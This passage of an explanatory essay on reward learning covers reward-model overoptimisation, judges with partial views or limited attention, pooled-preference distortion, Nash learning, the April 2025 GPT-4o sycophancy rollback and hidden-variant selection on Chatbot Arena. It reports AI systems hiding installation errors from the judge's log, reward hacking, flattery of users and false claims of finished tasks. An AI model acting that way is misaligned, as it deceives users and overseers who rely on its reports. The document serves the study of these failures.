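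Pooling the comparisons gave the last proxy about four times as much data as the first, which would help even if the new comparisons were no more informative than the old ones. But proxies that used only the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. So comparing the optimiser's current answers has a benefit beyond adding data.

Restarting each round from the original model also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' parameters worked better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

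Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed that each round continues from the last, which was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. This shows that a designer can't count on the next round to undo the damage from the previous one. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round and often went past the peak.

Checking only the average scores would also have missed part of the problem. In later rounds, the proxy's average score came close to the gold average, but the two score distributions diverged again as the policy moved further away.

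Exposing a reward model to the policy's own behaviour does not prevent exploitation without new verdicts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so the reward model scored replies in conversations the policy had helped create. The policy exploited the same repeated patterns as when it was trained on single replies.

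### Whether overoptimisation disappears

On this evidence, new comparisons usually delay overoptimisation and make it less severe, as the theory of coverage predicts. But the designer always optimises the last policy against a reward model that has not been trained on that policy's answers. If she keeps optimising after she stops collecting comparisons, she is again optimising a fixed proxy. The decline in the glucose simulation is an example.

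Overoptimisation could disappear in practice if the reward model became accurate for everything the optimiser could reach. The traffic and pandemic results are consistent with this, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed only that no decline appeared in the range they tested.

New comparisons can also remove one exploit but introduce another. In the reward-repair experiments, some rival methods improved and then got worse as they received more comparisons, because a small change in the learned reward could lead to a very different policy. A designer who looks only at the latest round may see that an old exploit has gone and miss a new one. Keeping the earlier comparisons and testing each policy against the same baseline makes this less likely.

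All the studies of repeated rounds used simulated judges, so every new comparison gave correct information about true value, apart from random noise. Human judges can make the same mistake in every round. New comparisons would then reinforce that mistake in the reward model, and the measured overoptimisation could shrink while the loss of true value grew.

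## Whether the person comparing is a sound guide

More comparisons bring a learned objective closer to the judge's choices. If those choices depart from the true objective, even learning them perfectly gives the designer only a proxy. The search for the doctor's metric avoided this problem by assuming that she answered consistently and weighed everything she cared about. Real judges often see only part of what a system does, and most datasets mix the choices of people who want different things.

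### Behaviour the judge cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a judge who sees only part of each run. She forms a belief about the rest and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Otherwise, she follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can discard error messages before they reach the log that the judge reads. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

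| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Do not install | 0.0 | −1.0 |

With unlimited comparisons, a reward model will learn the last column, and the optimised policy will hide errors. Showing errors would score higher only if the judge suspected that more than 80% of logs that show no errors hid a failure.

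Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the judge. If a policy looks best to her but isn't, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. *Deceptive inflation* means she overestimates its value more than she overestimates the other policy's. *Overjustification* means it has less true value than the other policy, but she underestimates it less. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

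The proof starts from the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the judge's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other policy, so this difference is larger for it. The judge must therefore overestimate it more on average, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar fault, to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant does something similar if it fills the log with output the user would rather not read, because the judge takes a log without that output as a sign that the assistant did nothing.

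A designer who knows what the judge believes after each observation can correct for those beliefs when inferring her values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated judge. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the judge's choices showed only the average value she placed on those two outcomes, not the value of each.

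When the choices do determine the values, small errors in the designer's account of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in what the designer learns. But the designer would still need such an account for a real person watching a complicated system, and Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about everything in a complex environment. As alternatives, they mention combining many partial views that take little effort with a few full inspections that take much more, or letting the judge question the system about what it did. Questioning helps only if the judge can find out what the system has actually represented about its actions.

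### Differences the judge does not notice

A judge with full access may still not look closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes her choices with the formula

log odds of choosing one answer = default + attention × true difference in value.

The log odds of choosing an answer are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person chooses it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they equal that answer's score minus the other's. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the answers.

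Suppose there is no default. If two answers differ by 0.2 and the judge's attention is 1, the log odds that she picks the better answer are 0.2, so she picks it 55% of the time. The log odds are the same if the answers differ by 4 but her attention is only 0.05. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores both pairs as near-ties, which is right for the first pair, but the second might consist of sound medical advice and advice with a serious, hard-to-spot error.

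Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. For the medical pair, Xing's lower bound implies that a designer needs at least 82 comparisons to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error, even if she knows the gap is 4. Halving the judge's attention raises the minimum to 325.

If attention varies between pairs, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best answer. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A might be careful but dense, so that comparing it with either of the others takes effort, while B and C are easy to tell apart. Judges choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. Yet if the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model scores A at about 0.98 and B at about 1.11, with C at 0, so an optimiser picks B.

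This happens because the fitted scores have to reproduce each answer's overall win rate. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, because B beats C so often. The model could fit all three pairs exactly only if the log odds for A over C equalled the sum of those for A over B and B over C. Here the log odds for A over C are 0.4, and the sum is 2.4.

Xing also proves that, without further restrictions, comparison data are compatible with any true values, given suitable levels of attention and defaults. A larger reward model can't solve this, so the designer needs another source of evidence. Xing suggests response times, and tests them on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times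 carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences.

These results come from a perceptual task in which both bars were fully visible. A buried error that a judge never notices should not affect how quickly they decide, so response times may be least useful in the cases that matter most.

### Disagreement hidden by pooling

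Most preference datasets combine the choices of many people. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 10 and A at 0. A wins the vote, but its average value is 0.6 and B's is 4. Every user chose correctly for herself, but the votes don't record how much each user cared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judge's choices but is missing from the data, such as who she is or what she needs that day. They show that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

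Borda count understates strong preferences because it counts only how many alternatives an answer beats. Suppose a judge's values for possible answers follow a normal distribution. An answer one standard deviation above her average beats 84% of the alternatives, and one four standard deviations above it beats nearly all of them. An advantage four times as large therefore raises the count by less than a fifth. In an example from the paper, low-income students are a minority who care strongly about hearing of Pell Grants, the US federal grants for students in financial need, and preference learning gives their preference too little weight.

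Borda count can reflect some information about how strongly people prefer an answer if the dataset includes more options. Suppose the example had eight more answers, which the majority ranked below both A and B and the minority ranked between B and A. A would still beat a random alternative 60% of the time, but B would do so 93% of the time and come first. This ranking is better, but it depends on which other answers the designer happened to include.

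*Distortion* measures how much value such methods can lose. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. In the original example, choosing A over B gives a ratio of 4/0.6, or about 6.7. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2 when β is large, where β expresses how reliably each judge picks the option she values more. With a β of 20, even the best method can guarantee only about a tenth of the achievable value.

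The guarantee gets weaker as individual judges become more consistent, because the votes reflect how weak a preference is only through inconsistent choices. Suppose we rescale the values so that the 40% minority has 1 at stake and the 60% majority has 0.1. If β is 10, members of the majority choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B, so B wins with 56% of the votes. If β is 20, the majority chooses A 88% of the time and A wins with 53%.

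Gölz and colleagues find that the standard method, which trains a reward model and then optimises it, does worse than this optimum. When a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the designer doesn't draw the options in each pair independently from the same distribution. These worst-case results don't measure how much value is lost on real data, but they show that a well-trained reward model isn't guaranteed to serve the average user.

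### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooled preferences can also fail to form a ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) gives an example with three policies. Each produces one of three outputs with equal probability, and the judge always prefers the output with the higher number.

| Policy | Possible outputs | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | Policy 2, in 5 of 9 pairings |
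| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | Policy 3, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | Policy 1, in 5 of 9 pairings |

No set of scores can put policy 1 above policy 2, policy 2 above policy 3 and policy 3 above policy 1. The judge ranks the nine outputs consistently, but her comparisons of the policies form this cycle because a win by one point counts as much as a win by eight. If the numbers are the outputs' true values, all three policies average 5, and a judge who compared their averages would call them equal.

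Xing looked for such circles in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance. An excess this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so a single score per model cannot fully explain the votes. But the misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling different people and prompts could have caused it as easily as uneven attention.

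Nash learning from human feedback dispenses with scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the answers that judges prefer. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) formulates it, the aim is the policy

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′).

The two sides are interchangeable, so such a policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, counting a tie as half a win. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name "von Neumann winner". If the three policies above are the only ones available, the solution is to pick one at random each time. Each policy then wins exactly half its contests against the mixture.

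In practice, designers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, subtracts τ times each player's KL divergence from that player's side of the game. The guarantee then becomes

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ × (KL of π* − KL of π′).

π* may win only 40% of comparisons against a rival policy if τ is 0.01 and π* is 5 nats from the reference policy while the rival is 15 nats away.

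Nash learning's guarantee is about votes and does not directly cover value. If the only answers are A and B from the pooled example, it always chooses A, because A beats B 60% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, which makes it a better choice than the standard method when worst-case performance is a concern. Even the lowest possible distortion can be large, however.

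A policy chosen by comparisons also reflects every mistake the judge makes. In the installation example, suppose the judge always chooses the log that looks better to her and tosses a coin when two look equally good. She prefers the policy that hides errors 62.5% of the time over the honest policy and 75% of the time over the policy that never installs, so the policy that hides errors is the solution to the game.

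### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies already ask people to compare whole candidate models before releasing them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the new model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

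The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests record ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

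The users may have reported accurately what they liked. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone who rates an answer straight away can say whether it was pleasant to read, but she can't yet know whether it will lead her to do something rash, and a short trial shows few such consequences.

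The A/B test was also a poor check on this error, because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test. The planner study had the same weakness when one author both trained the reward model and checked its rankings. The expert testers were more useful because they looked for something other than approval, even though they could not say what the fault was.

OpenAI's own early account gives no figures for the tests and doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. It does show that a company can compare two candidate models, get a favourable result from users and still release the one that is worse by its own standards. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative doubts even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

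### Private variants in a public arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare models on a much larger scale, using their own prompts. The site turns their votes into a public ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private variants of a model, then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the site.

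Publishing only the best score overstates a model's quality even if every vote is sound, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company tests 25 equally good variants, and each score equals the same true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The highest of 25 standard normal draws averages 1.97, so the best score exceeds the true value by about 2s on average.

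| Variants tested | Average overstatement of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The company loses nothing by releasing the winner, since all its variants are equally good, but people who use the ranking to choose between companies can end up with a worse model. If s is 10 points, a rival model that is truly 15 points better but enters only once will finish below the selected variant about two times in three.

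Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports simulations, but it puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

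The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. They also said the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. By their own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. They added that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some participants knew of the option.

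The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than it seems. An advantage of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation, s, of about 5 points. The confidence intervals for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies an s of about 10 points if they are 95% intervals. Both figures are plausible for different numbers of votes, since s halves when the number of votes quadruples. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need an s of about 65 points, far more than noise produced in either case. Attributing a gain to ordinary noise does not defend the selection, because selecting the best-scoring variant exploits that noise.

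Arena is right that fresh votes remove the overstatement, because they played no part in choosing the winner. It is also right that real variants differ, so testing several can find one that voters truly prefer. But fresh votes come from the same kind of judge. If voters tend to prefer confident or flattering answers, the company will select the variant that is best at giving them, and new voters will tend to prefer it too.

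The Llama 4 release suggests that companies do adapt to these voters. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version there was customised to optimise for human preference, and they promised to add the version Meta had released to the public (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising the site's share of the training data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions in the same style, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. This objection is fair, so the experiment shows that the model adapted to that judge but only suggests that models can adapt to the site's voters.

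### Correcting for luck

The calculation for 25 variants assumes independent errors, but variants of one model often make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each score's error is common to all 25 variants, only the other half can affect which variant is selected, and the overstatement falls from 1.97 to about 1.4 standard deviations. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a company's lead must be to count as evidence of a better model. In its illustrative cases, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

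Outsiders can't measure how correlated the hidden variants are, so Yang and Chen report how many variants a published lead could survive under each assumed correlation. The correlation is likely to be high when the variants answer the same fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets different visitors and prompts, the errors are probably closer to independent.

There is reason to doubt small leads even without selection among hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test questions instead of votes. In 391 of those pairs, the lead lacked statistical support even before they allowed for hidden variants.

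Anyone with the full table of results can estimate how much of the winner's score is due to luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again, and measure how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then scale the excess down, because a smaller sample is noisier. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the method lowered their scores by 0.9 percentage points. In 2025, a new record on that benchmark typically beat the previous one by only 0.8 points.

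To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. The method corrects only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains. It would not correct for a judge's preference for flattery, because that preference is the same in every sample.

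### Changes to the arena

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants. If a company releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A company that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but not what voters like.

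Arena has also begun to correct some of its voters' biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from a format introduced in 2026 favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model so that they no longer affect the scores. This works because Arena knows where each answer appeared and which company made each model. To correct for a preference for flattery in the same way, it would first have to measure how flattering each answer is.

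Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files it produces or ask the model to try again. In October it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims that a task was finished. These signals can reveal faults that a voter would miss, but they are proxies too. The original score for responding to corrections, for example, measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right earned no credit, so Arena changed the formula in September.
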